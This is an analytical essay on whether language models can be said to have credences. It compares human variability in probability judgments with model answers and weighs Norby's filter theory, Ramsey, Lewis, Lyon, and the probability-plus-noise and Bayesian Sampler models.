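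### What the human figures can set as a standard

The figures from Sundh and colleagues and from de Bresser differ, partly because they measured different things.

| Source | Time between answers | What changed | Approximate noise in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundh and colleagues | Minutes | Position in the session | Median at most 0.1, but 0.17 to 0.26 when answers average 0.5 |
| De Bresser | Median of one week | Wording, answer scale and preceding questions | 0.13 to 0.17 |

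Sundh and colleagues did not reword their questions, so their figures are comparable only with fresh runs of an identical prompt. In the invented river example, repeating one wording produced a standard deviation of 8 points around an average of 75%, which would be unremarkable in a person. The standard deviation across four wordings was 11 points. That is smaller than the noise de Bresser found, but his surveys also changed the answer scale and the preceding questions, so his figures don't show how much difference wording alone makes.

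Even when people and models answer identical questions, comparing their consistency is not quite fair. People can remember their first answers, which makes them look steadier than they are, while a model in a new session normally has no access to its earlier answers. Memory is a serious concern within one sitting, though mixing 40 or 60 questions together makes particular answers harder to recall. Longer gaps weaken memory but give people time to learn something, which makes them look less steady. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel.

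Averages also hide differences between people. In *Plinko* (2021), people reported their expectations about a game in which a ball falls through rows of pegs, then reported them again a few minutes later, after an unpleasant distraction. The reports reflected something persistent in each person, but the distribution of similarity between a person's two reports had two peaks, as though some people repeated themselves closely and others did not. More confident people also tended to repeat their reports more closely. The researchers say that a proper test would need hours or days between reports. If the pattern holds, an average human spread describes neither group well.

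### The argument from parity

Someone who wants to defend model credences can put the human data to work as follows:

1. People have credences.
2. People's answers to the same question vary by a certain amount.
3. So an agent can have credences even though its answers vary by that amount.
4. A particular model's answers vary no more than that.
5. So the variation is no reason to deny that the model has credences.

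This conclusion removes one objection to attributing credences to the model but gives no positive reason to do so. A program that answered 80% to every question would vary less than any person, but nobody would credit it with a belief about the Danube. We attribute credences to people partly because their reports are steady and partly because credences help explain what they do.

The step from the first two premises to the third is open to doubt, because people may have credences in general without having one for every question a psychologist asks. A student may have a real degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow but none about the chance that the weather on a random day will be "typical" given that it is not "normal", which is the kind of question some of Sundh and colleagues' participants had to answer. If so, the least steady answers could be the ones that don't express a credence,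 and including them would make the tolerance too wide.

Freeder and colleagues' work on political opinions makes this a serious possibility, because the voters whose answers changed most were those who knew least about where the candidates stood. A model should be compared with human judgments where we have independent reason to think a credence exists, such as a forecaster's judgments about local rain. Neither Sundh and colleagues nor de Bresser separated those judgments from the rest.

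The first premise is also open to doubt. Norby denies that people have stable stored degrees of belief. On this view, if large variation counts against a stable credence in a model, it also counts against one in a person. A spread of 0.2 in people's answers is then further reason to doubt the first premise, so it cannot also show how much a credence may vary. A defender of human credences cannot reply by citing the probabilities people report, because the dispute is about what those reports mean.

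People's preferences between monetary gambles also vary considerably over short periods, as Sanborn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise in Cognition*. A behaviourist who derives credences from choices therefore still has to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate.

A middle position is that people have vague credences. Wallsten and Budescu (1983) related the results they reviewed to a view of this kind. A person whose confidence is somewhere between 60% and 80% has to choose a single number each time a researcher asks, and may choose a different one each time. This view keeps the argument's first premise. A model with the same spread could then have a vague credence, but the human data would not support the claim that it has a precise credence of 0.75.

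If people have credences, the data rule out some very strict standards of stability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the ideal of a coherent judge who, given no new information, gives the same probability every time. People fall far short of that ideal. Suppose a rule denied credences to any agent whose answers to an identical question had a standard deviation above 0.1. It would exclude many of the students Sundh and colleagues studied, at least on questions where their answers averaged 50%, because the fitted standard deviations there are 0.17 to 0.26. Anyone who applied this rule to models would have to apply it to the students too, or explain why the same variation matters less in a person.

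The human figures cannot set an upper limit on variation in the same way, because a believer could, for all we know, be less steady than people are. A model whose answers vary twice as much as a person's may have no settled attitude, or it may have one that its answers reflect poorly.

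## The argument that unstable confidence is not a stored credence

The argument from parity assumes that people have credences. Norby, in *Uncertainty without all the doubt* (2015), denies this, at least in the sense most philosophers intend. He agrees that people can be more or less sure of things, and that a theory of plain yes-or-no belief cannot explain everything they do. But he thinks a person largely forms her degree of confidence when she consults her opinion, and has no such degree stored beforehand.

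### The storage hypothesis

Norby argues against what he calls the storage hypothesis, the view that degrees of belief are stable attitudes that predict and explain a person's judgments and choices across many situations. He compares these attitudes to a map in a pocket, which is the same each time its owner takes it out unless she has learned something or thought something through in the meantime.

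The hypothesis is attractive because a change in one attitude can explain several changes in what a person is likely to do, as one of his examples shows. When a driver grows more confident that her car has fuel injection, she becomes more likely to buy injector cleaner when it goes on sale, to tell people that the car is fuel-injected, and to blame an injector when the engine has trouble.

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that the mind really contains these degrees, perhaps written in the brain in something like sentences. The weak form holds only that people behave as if their minds contained them. A behaviourist can accept the weak form, and so can an economist who uses credences to model choices without any view about what goes on in the head.

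Even the weak form has to support predictions. Suppose a woman's bets on Monday suggest that she is 70% confident of rain on Saturday. If the storage hypothesis is true, an observer can use that 70% to predict whether she will hire a tent on Tuesday, provided she hasn't seen a new forecast. If her confidence depends on the decision in front of her, the observer needs to know how confident she will be when she thinks about tents, and can't be sure of that from Monday's bets.

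The hypothesis doesn't require people to obey the rules of probability, maximise expected utility, or have finely graded confidence. Someone with only five degrees of belief, from "certain" to "certainly not", could satisfy it. Showing that people are bad at probability therefore wouldn't refute it. To refute it, Norby has to show that people's confidence changes without new evidence or reasoning to explain the change.

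### The lottery ticket and the ten robots

Norby's main example is a man called Lot, who has a ticket in a lottery with a very large prize and a very small chance of winning. If someone mentions the ticket, Lot says that he almost certainly won't be able to afford a new car this year, though he might. But when he wonders whether he will be driving an expensive sports car to work next year, he doesn't think of the ticket and takes it for granted that he won't. He has learned nothing new about the lottery in between. Norby notices the same pattern in himself. He gives a small probability to being a brain in a vat, but he usually thinks about his body as if he were certain he had one.

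Some philosophers say that people tend to ignore improbable events. Norby replies that this describes the pattern without explaining it. He bases his own explanation on psychological research on memory. When people make a judgment, they retrieve a small and partly random selection of the possibilities they have stored, a process he calls stochastic recall. They then divide all their confidence among those they retrieved. If Lot retrieves only the possibility that he can't afford a car, he gives it all his confidence and so treats it as certain.

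Invented numbers show what this does to a set of repeated answers. Suppose Lot might also get a bonus at work, and that he thinks of the bonus on a fraction *r* of the occasions when he considers the car. When he thinks of it, he is 80% confident that he can't afford one. Otherwise he is 100% confident. Then

average confidence = 1 − 0.2*r*

standard deviation = 0.2 × √(*r*(1 − *r*))

If Lot thinks of the bonus half the time, his confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If he thinks of it one time in ten, it averages 98% with a standard deviation of 6 points. What he has stored is the same in both cases. In the first case, he is never 90% confident, even though that is his average.

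A defender of stored credences can object that Lot hasn't forgotten the ticket at all. He may have judged, quite reasonably, that such a tiny chance was irrelevant to his plans. Norby thinks experiments are needed to settle this, and he describes one that he ran with Jonathan Phillips. They taught people about two categories of made-up objects, such as cartoon robots. Of the robots with a certain feature, 90% belonged to one category, which Norby calls High, and 10% to the other, which he calls Low. People then saw ten new robots with the feature and could win a small prize by saying correctly whether all ten belonged to High. The chance that they did was

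0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so "no" was the right answer about two times in three. A significant majority said "yes".

Control conditions suggested that people had learned the 90% figure and were not just making arithmetic mistakes. When they had to think about all ten robots at once instead of one by one, they were more likely to say that at least one belonged to Low. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had dismissed the 10% chance as irrelevant, since it mattered to the prize.

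The experiment provides only limited evidence, because Norby cites it as unpublished, preliminary work and gives no sample size or percentages. A storage theorist could also reply that if people had learned the 90% figure, they may have had a stored credence of 0.9 that each robot belonged to High and failed to use it. But the storage hypothesis is supposed to help predict what people do, and a credence they don't use in a relevant decision, even when they could win money, predicts very little.

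### When a fuller description changes the probability

Lotteries and brains in vats are unusual cases, and a defender of stored credences might set them aside. Norby's other main evidence comes from more ordinary questions. To unpack an event is to describe it as a list of the separate ways it could happen. In his example, Colleen may go to college, which is the same as going to U of State, to State A&M or to some other college. An experimenter could ask for any of the following:

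- *p*₁, the chance that she goes to college;
- *p*₂, the chance that she goes to "U of State or State A&M or some other college";
- *p*₃, *p*₄ and *p*₅, the chances of the three possibilities, each asked about on a separate occasion.

Norby reports that Tversky and Koehler (1994) and later researchers often found the pattern

*p*₁ < *p*₂ < *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅

To use invented numbers, Colleen might answer 60% to the plain question and 68% to the list, and then give the separate possibilities 35%, 25% and 30%, which add up to 90%. Tversky and Koehler compared the effect to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the map becomes more detailed. Naming a possibility makes it easier to think of reasons it might happen.

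The step from 60% to 68% challenges the storage hypothesis more directly, because both questions concern the same event. The step from 68% to 90% could come from credences that are steady but incoherent. Colleen might have stable credences of 35%, 25% and 30% in the three possibilities and never have noticed that they add up to more than her credence in going to college. Norby's explanation is that when she considers U of State alone, she may not think of other colleges she could attend instead. That is plausible, but the sum alone isn't enough to establish it. The experimenters also put the different versions to different people, so their results show how the average answer changed but not how much any one person would have changed her answer.

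Unpacking can also lower probability judgments, as Sloman and colleagues (2004) found when they listed untypical examples. People may judge that someone is less likely to buy "a strawberry slicer or an oyster knife or some other utensil" than to buy a kitchen utensil, although the two descriptions cover the same purchases. The size and direction of the effect depend on what the details bring to mind, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer to a detailed question.

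Redden and Frederick (2011) found that people can prefer one gamble to another even when they give both the same chance of winning, which is a problem for predicting choices from the probabilities people report. They described two gambles on a fair die. One paid $50 if the die came up even, and the other paid $50 if it came up 1, 4 or 6. People liked the first gamble more and rated it as likelier to win on a seven-point scale. Most of them then correctly put the chance of winning at 50% for both, and the difference in ratings remained even among those who did. The two gambles depend on different events, though, so this isn't a case of one event under two descriptions.

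Norby also cites work by Stewart and colleagues on how recently seen probabilities affect the way a person compares chances. An 80% chance of winning $100 seems further above a 70% chance if she has just seen several values between 70% and 80%. This is weaker evidence about credence, because she may still believe that the chances are exactly 80% and 70%. The values she has seen may change only how much the difference matters to her.

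### Proto-credences

Lot must have something in his memory between the times he thinks about cars, or he could never recall the ticket. Norby calls this stored state a proto-credence. It represents a possibility that Lot thinks might be actual, but it has no degree of confidence.

The degree comes later, in a two-stage process. First, something has to determine which options and possibilities Lot will consider, a stage Norby calls decision set-up. Lot then makes the decision, taking only those options and possibilities into account. Most of the set-up has to be automatic. If people always had to decide deliberately what to consider, each of those decisions would need an earlier decision about what to consider, and they could never begin.

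Norby likens decision set-up to a filter and calls his account the filter theory. All of Lot's proto-credences go into the filter, a few possibilities come out, and Lot assigns likelihoods to those few as though there were no others. On Norby's account, each possibility has a probability of getting through, which varies with the situation. For example, Lot is more likely to think of winning when he is holding a newly bought ticket. His behaviour is still predictable, but predicting it requires facts about his surroundings as well as his state of mind.

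The theory keeps a secondary sense in which people have credences. In this sense, Lot has a credence of 0.8 in a proposition if his decision set-up could lead him to treat it as 80% likely. He can therefore have several credences in the same proposition, and Norby suggests describing the proto-credence by the whole set. In the example of the bonus, the set contains 0.8 and 1. This set differs from an imprecise credence of "somewhere between 0.8 and 1", which would be a single vague attitude that Lot had all along. Norby's set doesn't include 0.9, because Lot never treats the proposition as 90% likely.

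Someone who wants a single true credence could choose the one Lot would have when most careful and reflective, or the lowest likelihood he would ever give the proposition. Norby mentions both options but is inclined to say that no particular credence is the one Lot has. The reflective option is stronger than this suggests, because a person who takes the time to list the alternatives may arrive at nearly the same figure each time. That figure would be a stable fact about her, though still a poor guide to her hurried choices.

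The Brains Blog hosted a symposium on the paper, with commentaries by Keith Frankish, Jennifer Nagel and Nicholas J.J. Smith. In the discussion, Frankish said that he and Norby both accepted some kind of stable implicit credence and thought that explicit credence, the kind people put into words, changes much more easily. He added that statements of belief in general are often decisions to adopt a premise for present purposes rather than reports of something remembered. So they agree that something lasts from one occasion to the next, but Frankish calls it a credence, while in Norby's paper it has no degree until the person consults it.

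### Replies on behalf of stored credences

Several philosophers, including Andy Egan and Robert Stalnaker, hold that a person can have different sets of credences for different situations. Lot would have one set for conversations about lotteries and another for thinking about his journey to work. Norby answers that this redescribes the facts without explaining them, because anyone can fit several sets of credences to any agent, however erratic, by adding a new set whenever the agent does something unexpected. He also thinks it gets the psychology wrong, since he holds that Lot forms a new attitude on the spot rather than selecting one he already has.

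The first criticism is fair when a theorist chooses the sets after seeing the behaviour, but less fair when the theory specifies in advance which set applies in each situation, because the behaviour could then show the theory to be wrong. Roger Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) partly does this. Clarke argues that degrees of belief depend on context, and that to believe something outright is to believe it to degree 1. As Norby describes the view, the degrees change with the possibilities that are relevant in the context. When Lot is planning his journeys, he can therefore have a credence of 1 that he won't be able to afford a car, and a lower one when someone mentions his ticket.

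On Clarke's view, Lot's change of confidence does not show that he lacks credences. Norby objects that Clarke supplies a formal framework without saying what the underlying mental states are. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects the view that a person's credence can be 1 in one context and lower in another while her evidence stays the same. Anyone who accepts Clarke's view still has to say what changed between the two contexts. Mentioning a lottery ticket makes a new possibility relevant. But "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann" raise the same possibilities, so Clarke's theory gives no obvious reason for confidence to differ between them.

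Another reply is that Lot switches from a degree of belief to an outright belief. He has a high credence that he won't be able to afford a car, but for everyday purposes he simply believes it and reasons from that belief. Weisberg's *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) gives this reply some independent support, drawing on cognitive psychology to argue that people have both outright and graded beliefs and that neither kind is more fundamental. If so, Lot's credence could stay the same while his outright belief guided what he did.

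Norby says that calling Lot's attitude an outright belief doesn't explain why he ignores his uncertainty in some situations and not in others. He also points out that this reply can't easily explain unpacking. Colleen gives going to college an intermediate probability under both descriptions, and a switch to outright belief would not turn 60% into 68%. Unpacking therefore counts against the reply as a general defence, though the reply might still be right about Lot.

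Staffel also argues, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, that if outright beliefs serve to simplify reasoning, the available ways of managing them alongside credences can make a person's attitudes incoherent, both at one time and over time. A defender of the switch may therefore have to accept some incoherence in order to make reasoning easier.

One could also say that theories of credence describe people only to the extent that they are rational, and that unpacking effects are lapses in rationality. Norby prefers a theory that covers systematic lapses too. He adds that the effects may not be irrational, since considering only a few possibilities could be a sensible use of limited time and memory.

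The most serious reply is that Norby's examples might be special cases in a mind whose credences are mostly steady. People may be steadier, for instance, when they think in frequencies, such as 3 days in 10, than when they think in probabilities. Norby accepts that only further research can settle this. He argues that unpacking, the die gambles and the influence of recently seen probabilities plausibly have different causes, which suggests that the instability isn't confined to a narrow set of circumstances. But three different causes could still affect only a small share of people's opinions. He gives good evidence that some apparent credences are formed on the spot, but much weaker evidence that nearly all of them are.

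Frankish raised a different difficulty on The Brains Blog. On an interpretivist view, a person's credences are whichever ones best make sense of her choices, and nothing needs to be stored in her head. Norby means his argument to cover such views. Frankish asked whether interpretation doesn't already assume stability, since it aims to find the stable attitudes that best explain what someone does. An interpretivist can admit that Lot's behaviour varies and still say that one set of credences fits it better than any other. To answer the interpretivist, Norby would have to show that even the best fit is too poor to be useful, which examples of variation alone don't do.

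### Imprecise and messy credences

Richard Holton and Terence Horgan also doubt that people have traditional credences, mainly because of the precision involved. As Jackson explains, both deny that people have credences with exact numerical values but accept that people are more confident of some things than of others. Holton thinks that keeping track of a number for every proposition would overwhelm a human mind. People usually simplify by treating one possibility as settled. When they can't, they hold what he calls a partial belief, which means treating both a proposition and its negation as live possibilities, without necessarily having a view about how probable each one is.

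Imprecision and instability are different problems. A woman whose confidence in rain is always "somewhere between 60% and 80%" has no exact credence, but she fits the storage hypothesis. Suppose another woman is exactly 60% confident whenever she thinks about tents and exactly 80% confident whenever she thinks about umbrellas. Her confidence is always precise, but she has no single stored credence. Norby says his argument applies to ranges of confidence as well as exact degrees, so replacing numbers with intervals doesn't avoid it.

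Jackson responds to doubts about precision by broadening the notion of credence to cover mental states of actual people, which can be "fuzzy, messy, irrational, and incoherent". They may sometimes be exact, as when someone considers a fair coin. She says hardly anyone in philosophy or psychology denies that people have credences in this sense. Her notion covers Holton's partial beliefs and Colleen's three probabilities that add up to too much. But a credence can be fuzzy and incoherent and still stay the same from one day to the next. Jackson doesn't say how far a credence may change each time its owner consults it, so she neither answers Norby nor concedes his point.

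An unsteady report does not obviously mean an unsteady credence, either. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022), Clarke argues that philosophers wrongly identify credence with felt confidence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced credence in the 1920s and 1930s as a technical generalisation of belief and tied it to choices. Ramsey observed that people often have no feeling about the things they believe most strongly, because they take them for granted. A feeling of confidence could therefore come and go while the credence stayed the same.

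Norby agrees that his subject is a lasting attitude and not a passing feeling, so his evidence about choices matters more than his evidence about reported probabilities. The ten-robots and die-gamble studies both bear on choice, but the first is unpublished and the second compares two different events. The unpacking studies are better established, but as Norby describes them they mostly concern stated judgments. A storage theorist could say the wording changed only how people expressed a steady credence.

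### What the argument rules out

Norby's argument is compatible with a stored credence changing in response to new evidence or reasoning. For example, Colleen's confidence that she will go to college might rise from 60% to 68% because a university offers her a place, or because she works out that she can pay the fees. The argument counts against a stored credence if her confidence rises only because the question named two universities, since consulting the attitude was then enough to change it.

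The boundary is not always clear. Reading the name "State A&M" might remind Colleen that its entry requirements are low. She already knew this, so it isn't new evidence, but using it to revise her estimate looks like ordinary reasoning. A storage theorist could explain many unpacking effects as small revisions prompted by reminders. Norby would reply that Colleen was relying on whatever came to mind, and that a different reminder would have led her to a different answer. The storage theorist's explanation is weaker when a rewording contains no reminder.

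Norby gives no numerical limit on how much confidence may vary, and none follows from his argument, which depends on why confidence changed rather than how far. A fall from 90% to 10% after bad news is compatible with a stored credence, but a two-point shift caused only by the act of answering would show that the exact figure was not stored. Such a small shift would hardly make a prediction less accurate, though, and the purpose of the storage hypothesis is prediction. People's answers to repeated questions vary by much more than two points, but, as with Converse's survey respondents, the size of the variation doesn't show whether the attitudes or the reports are unstable.

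## Accounts on which varying reports can express one credence

Norby argues against stored degrees of belief. Other writers treat a credence as something underlying a person's reports and choices, so the reports can vary while the credence stays the same. They disagree about what stays fixed, and only the psychologists among them predict how much the reports will vary.

### Readiness to act

For Frank Ramsey, the degree of a belief was a causal property of it, roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. In "Truth and Probability", an essay of 1926, he imagines standing at a crossroads, fairly sure which road is right, and seeing someone across the fields who could direct him. The surer he is, the less far he will walk to ask. If reaching the right place is worth *r* to him, reaching the wrong one is worth *w*, and the longest walk he would accept costs him *c*, then

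degree of belief = 1 − *c* / (*r* − *w*)

Suppose a traveler values the right destination 10 units more than the wrong one and would give up at most 2 of those units to walk and find out which road is right. He then believes to degree 0.8 that he is on the right road.

The calculation can go wrong while the belief stays the same. If his feet are sore, he will accept only a shorter walk, and an observer who doesn't know about his feet will overestimate his confidence. Ramsey thought bets for money were inexact for similar reasons. Some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and being offered a bet may change a person's opinion, much as a charge placed in an electric field to measure it can disturb the field.

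Ramsey also compared a degree of belief to a time interval, which he thought had no precise meaning until someone specified how to measure it. He accepted that different procedures could give different answers, but *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* makes clear that he wasn't an operationalist, someone who defines a quantity as the result of a measuring procedure. A language model that reports 80% and accepts odds implying 70% could therefore have one degree of belief that the two methods measure differently.

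This defence works less well for rewordings. If every phrasing counted as a separate method of measurement, there would be a separate degree of belief for each one, and none would help predict what the model does next. Ramsey gives no percentage-point limit on variation. On his account, the evidence against a credence would be that careful measurements of someone's readiness to act were only weakly related.

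Ramsey later moved away from this view. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. A set of choices can meet this condition without a psychological state that lasts from one choice to the next.

### Credence as a basic concept

Eriksson and Hájek, who came up with the indifferent monk, reject definitions of credence in terms of bets, preferences or a role in decisions, including Ramsey's and Lewis's. They propose to leave the concept undefined and to justify it by the theory it makes possible, probabilism, which holds that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Electric charge is a rough comparison, since an electron has a charge whatever a faulty instrument shows, and nobody has to define charge as an instrument reading.

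On this proposal, reports and choices are only evidence of a credence, so the credence could stay the same however much they vary. A defender of model credences could therefore blame any variation on the reports. But the credence still has to explain something. There is no reason to attribute it if "the model is 75% confident that the Danube is longer" predicts the model's answer to a fifth wording no better than a list of the words in the prompt does. Eriksson and Hájek's theory also concerns rational belief, so explaining a person who breaks the rules of probability requires adding some psychology to it.

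### The interpretation that fits best

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes and desires. He answered that Karl's attitudes are those that best satisfy certain principles of common-sense psychology. The two most relevant here are that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be roughly those we would have had with his evidence and upbringing. The fit has to hold only "for the most part, more or less".

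Lewis was inclined to begin with Karl's behaviour as a whole, without giving his speech special attention. On this approach, a reply of "62%" is one action among many, and Karl could have a credence of 0.75 without ever saying so. But Lewis did expect people's beliefs to normally show in what they are disposed to say, so a credence that hardly ever matched Karl's words would need an explanation, such as a motive to deceive.

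In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that Lewis required more of Karl's credences than that they fit his behaviour. Karl must also have inner physical states that respond to evidence and cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense expects of beliefs and desires. The numbers describe the causal role of those states, much as a temperature describes the state of a gas. Elliott adds that Lewis did not expect perfect rationality and preferred to interpret a person's whole system of beliefs and desires at once. A credence about the Danube must therefore also make sense alongside Karl's other opinions about rivers.

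In the simplified version that Elliott sets out, credences change only in response to evidence, so a shift caused by wording alone is an exception to a credence's normal role. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, allowed exceptions and explained why using a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having a certain number in register 17 because of what that state does in most 58Cs. A defective 58C in the same state also has that number in the register, even though the state lacks its usual effects there. But Lewis held that such failures can't be too common, because the state gets its meaning from its usual role.

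If a language model's confidence shifted with nearly every rewording, the shifts would no longer be exceptions, and the case for a credence would be weak. It is also unclear which kind a language model belongs to. A state might play a steady role in one version of a model but an erratic role across the whole family. Lewis thought that when the choice of kind is unsettled and makes a difference, the attitudes are indeterminate to that extent.

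Lewis also suggested that when several interpretations of a person tie for best, we could attribute only what they have in common. Suppose Karl almost always agrees to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the Danube is the longer river, almost always refuses to pay more than 80, and wavers in between. Credences of 0.72, 0.75 and 0.79 fit this behavior about equally well, so on this suggestion we would attribute only a credence between 0.7 and 0.8. If the best interpretations ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, we could predict little about what Karl will do from what they have in common.

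### Rough credences

A credence may be no more precise than "somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8". Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, describes two reasons why someone who says she is 80% sure of rain might be unable to say why she didn't choose 79% or 81%. She may have an exact credence that she can't report exactly, just as a marble has an exact mass that a kitchen scale can only approximate. Or her credence may have no exact value, just as a cloud has no exact mass because it has no sharp boundary.

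A rough credence need not be a failing. In one of Lyon's examples, an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportions. A credence of 0.3 that a randomly drawn ball is black seems right. For blue, the evidence supports only a range from 0 to 0.7, and some philosophers hold that the credence should be that whole range. Lyon argues that exact ranges are also imperfect descriptions of most people's opinions, because people's confidence rarely has a sharp edge like the one at 70% in "80 ± 10%".

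If a language model has a rough credence, the range of that credence stays fixed, while the number the model reports can vary within it. Explaining why one wording produces 87% and another 62% would also require an account of how the model picks a number. And attributing a rough credence tells us nothing if a researcher draws the range around whatever answers the model gave. She needs to find the range in another way, perhaps from the bets the model accepts and refuses, and then check whether new answers fall inside it.

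### Random answers from a fixed probability

Psychologists have proposed two models of human judgment in which variation is part of how people arrive at a probability. In both, a person has a fixed underlying probability, θ, for each event but can't access it directly. When asked about the event, she remembers or imagines a few instances, which come to mind in proportion to θ, and works out an answer from them. The θs for related events obey the rules of probability but needn't be accurate. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* gives the example of someone whose θ for a fair coin is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails.

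Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people reason according to probability theory but with random noise, an account now known as probability theory plus noise. In a simple version, a person misreads each instance with a small probability *d*, so that she sometimes counts a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. Her average answer is then

(1 − *d*)θ + *d*(1 − θ) = *d* + (1 − 2*d*)θ

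With *d* = 0.1, an event whose θ is 0.9 gets an average answer of 0.82, and one whose θ is 0.1 gets 0.18. Random errors therefore bias the average answer towards the middle of the scale.

The bias cancels in some combinations of answers. One example is a person's probability for A plus their probability for B, minus their probabilities for "A and B" and for "A or B". The result should be zero, and noise leaves the average at zero because *d* is added twice and subtracted twice. Costello and Watts found in data from two experiments that people's judgments came very close to probability theory for combinations of this kind. In other combinations, such as A plus "B but not A" minus "A or B", *d* is added twice but subtracted only once, so the average is *d* instead of zero.

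This supports the idea that orderly probabilities lie behind disorderly answers, but the combinations alone can't establish it. A person who answered 50% to every question would also get zero on the balanced combination and a positive number on the unbalanced one. The idea also requires that a person's answers differ from one event to another.

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same bias as a sensible response to having few instances. Suppose a woman at a fair wonders whether she could knock down a coconut with one throw, and remembers a single attempt, which succeeded. Her success rate is 100%, but it would be rash to conclude that she can't miss. In the Bayesian Sampler, she combines this memory with a general assumption about probabilities, called a prior, which has the same effect as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary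 failures. With β = 1, she has two successes in three throws and answers 67%.

If she brings *N* instances to mind and *x* of them are successes, her answer is

(*x* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

The number of successes varies from one occasion to the next. When the instances are independent, *x* has an average of *N*θ and a variance of *N*θ(1 − θ). Adding β raises the average of *x* and leaves its variance alone. Dividing by *N* + 2β divides the average by that amount and the variance by its square. So

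average answer = (*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

variance = *N*θ(1 − θ) / (*N* + 2β)²

With ten instances and β = 1, the results are as follows.

| θ | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

A person whose θ is 0.5 will answer at most 33% or at least 67% on about a third of occasions, even though θ stays the same. If her θ is 0.9, she never answers 90%, because the closest answers that ten instances allow are 83% and 92%. Her answers average 83% however many are collected, so a researcher has to correct for β to recover 90%.

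More instances would make her steadier, but slowly. With 40 instead of ten, the standard deviation at θ = 0.5 falls from 0.13 to about 0.075. Zhu and colleagues cite Jacob Bernoulli's estimate that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be nearly certain of being within 0.02 of the underlying probability. If people do judge by sampling, it would be unreasonable to expect their repeated answers to agree to within a percentage point or two.

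### Estimating *N* and β

With θ = 0.8, *N* = 10 and β = 1, the Bayesian Sampler almost exactly reproduces the average and standard deviation of the invented river answers. This is no evidence that the answers came from a fixed θ, because three adjustable parameters can match two observed numbers in many ways.

Better evidence would come from estimating the numbers on some questions and predicting the answers to others. On average, the unbalanced combination above leaves β/(*N* + 2β), which plays the part of *d* in the noise model, so a researcher can estimate *d* from those combinations. She can then ask many questions several times each. If *m* is the average answer to a question, the formulas above give

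variance = [*m*(1 − *m*) − *d*(1 − *d*)] / *N*

Plotting the variance against *m*(1 − *m*) should therefore give a straight line with slope 1/*N*, and β can then be calculated as *dN*/(1 − 2*d*).

Sundh and colleagues' equation for people's repeated answers has this form. The figures from their first experiment imply a β of about 0.24 and an *N* of about 2.7, which means that people answered after thinking of only two or three instances. Zhu and colleagues had estimated a similar β, 0.27, from quite different data, the frequency of phrases such as "fair chance" and "likely" in a large collection of British English. The agreement is encouraging, but the equation describes a whole group of participants, who may have differed a good deal, and misread questions would make the estimate of *N* too low.

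The two psychological models make the same average predictions for simple events but predict different amounts of scatter. With the simple misreading rule, the variance is *m*(1 − *m*)/*N*, with nothing subtracted. The difference is clearest when an event's θ is 1, where the Bayesian Sampler with *N* = 10 and β = 1 gives 92% every time, while a person who misreads some instances still varies. The line in Sundh and colleagues' first experiment crosses the axis below zero, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. But when Zhu and colleagues compared how well the models fitted the distribution of individual answers, the better model depended on the sample size they assumed.

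Evidence against a fixed θ would include balanced combinations that did not average zero, or scatter that did not peak in the middle of the scale. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people draw larger samples when more is at stake, so higher rewards should make answers steadier. If the best estimate of *N* were zero, the person would be answering 50% to everything from the prior alone, without using θ.

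The user of a language model controls much of the randomness in its answers. At temperature zero, repeated answers hardly vary, so the estimate of *N* becomes enormous, even though the model hasn't changed. So although *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports human-like scatter in language models, this scatter doesn't show that they produce answers by sampling instances, as people might.

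### When a rewording moves the average

The fixed-θ models can explain part of Norby's evidence about Colleen and college. Suppose her θ for going to college is 0.6, made up of 0.3 for U of State, 0.2 for State A&M and 0.1 for all other colleges. With *N* = 10 and β = 1, her average answer to the plain question is 58%, while her average answers for the three possibilities are 33%, 25% and 17%, which add up to 75%. The models pull each answer towards 50% separately, so the three answers add up to more than the single one even though her underlying probabilities are steady and coherent.

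The models don't explain why people give the list of colleges a higher probability than plain "college". Both descriptions have the same θ and should get the same average answer. Random scatter can make two particular answers differ, but it can't make the averages differ over many answers.

A defender might say that some wordings prompt people to consider fewer instances. If θ is 0.8 and β is 1, cutting *N* from 10 to 2 lowers the average answer from 75% to 65%. This explanation is testable. A smaller sample can pull the average towards 50% but not past it, so it can't account for a rewording that moves a person's average answer from 60% to 40%. At this θ, a smaller sample should also make the answers more scattered.

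Zhu and colleagues explain the effect of longer descriptions differently. When a question mentions "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", people may begin their memory search with the examples named. Examples that are easy to recall bring more lawyers to mind and raise the answer, while rare ones hinder the search and lower it. But this makes the average answer depend on where the search begins as well as on θ, so the shift comes from an addition to the model, not from the scatter around θ.

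The later *Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) extends the approach to choices and response times, using samples that depend on one another. In such a sampler, the starting point usually matters less as it draws more samples. An experiment could therefore test whether people's answers to the short and long descriptions of an event converge when they have more time to think. If they do, both answers may come from one θ. If the gap remains, each description may have its own θ.

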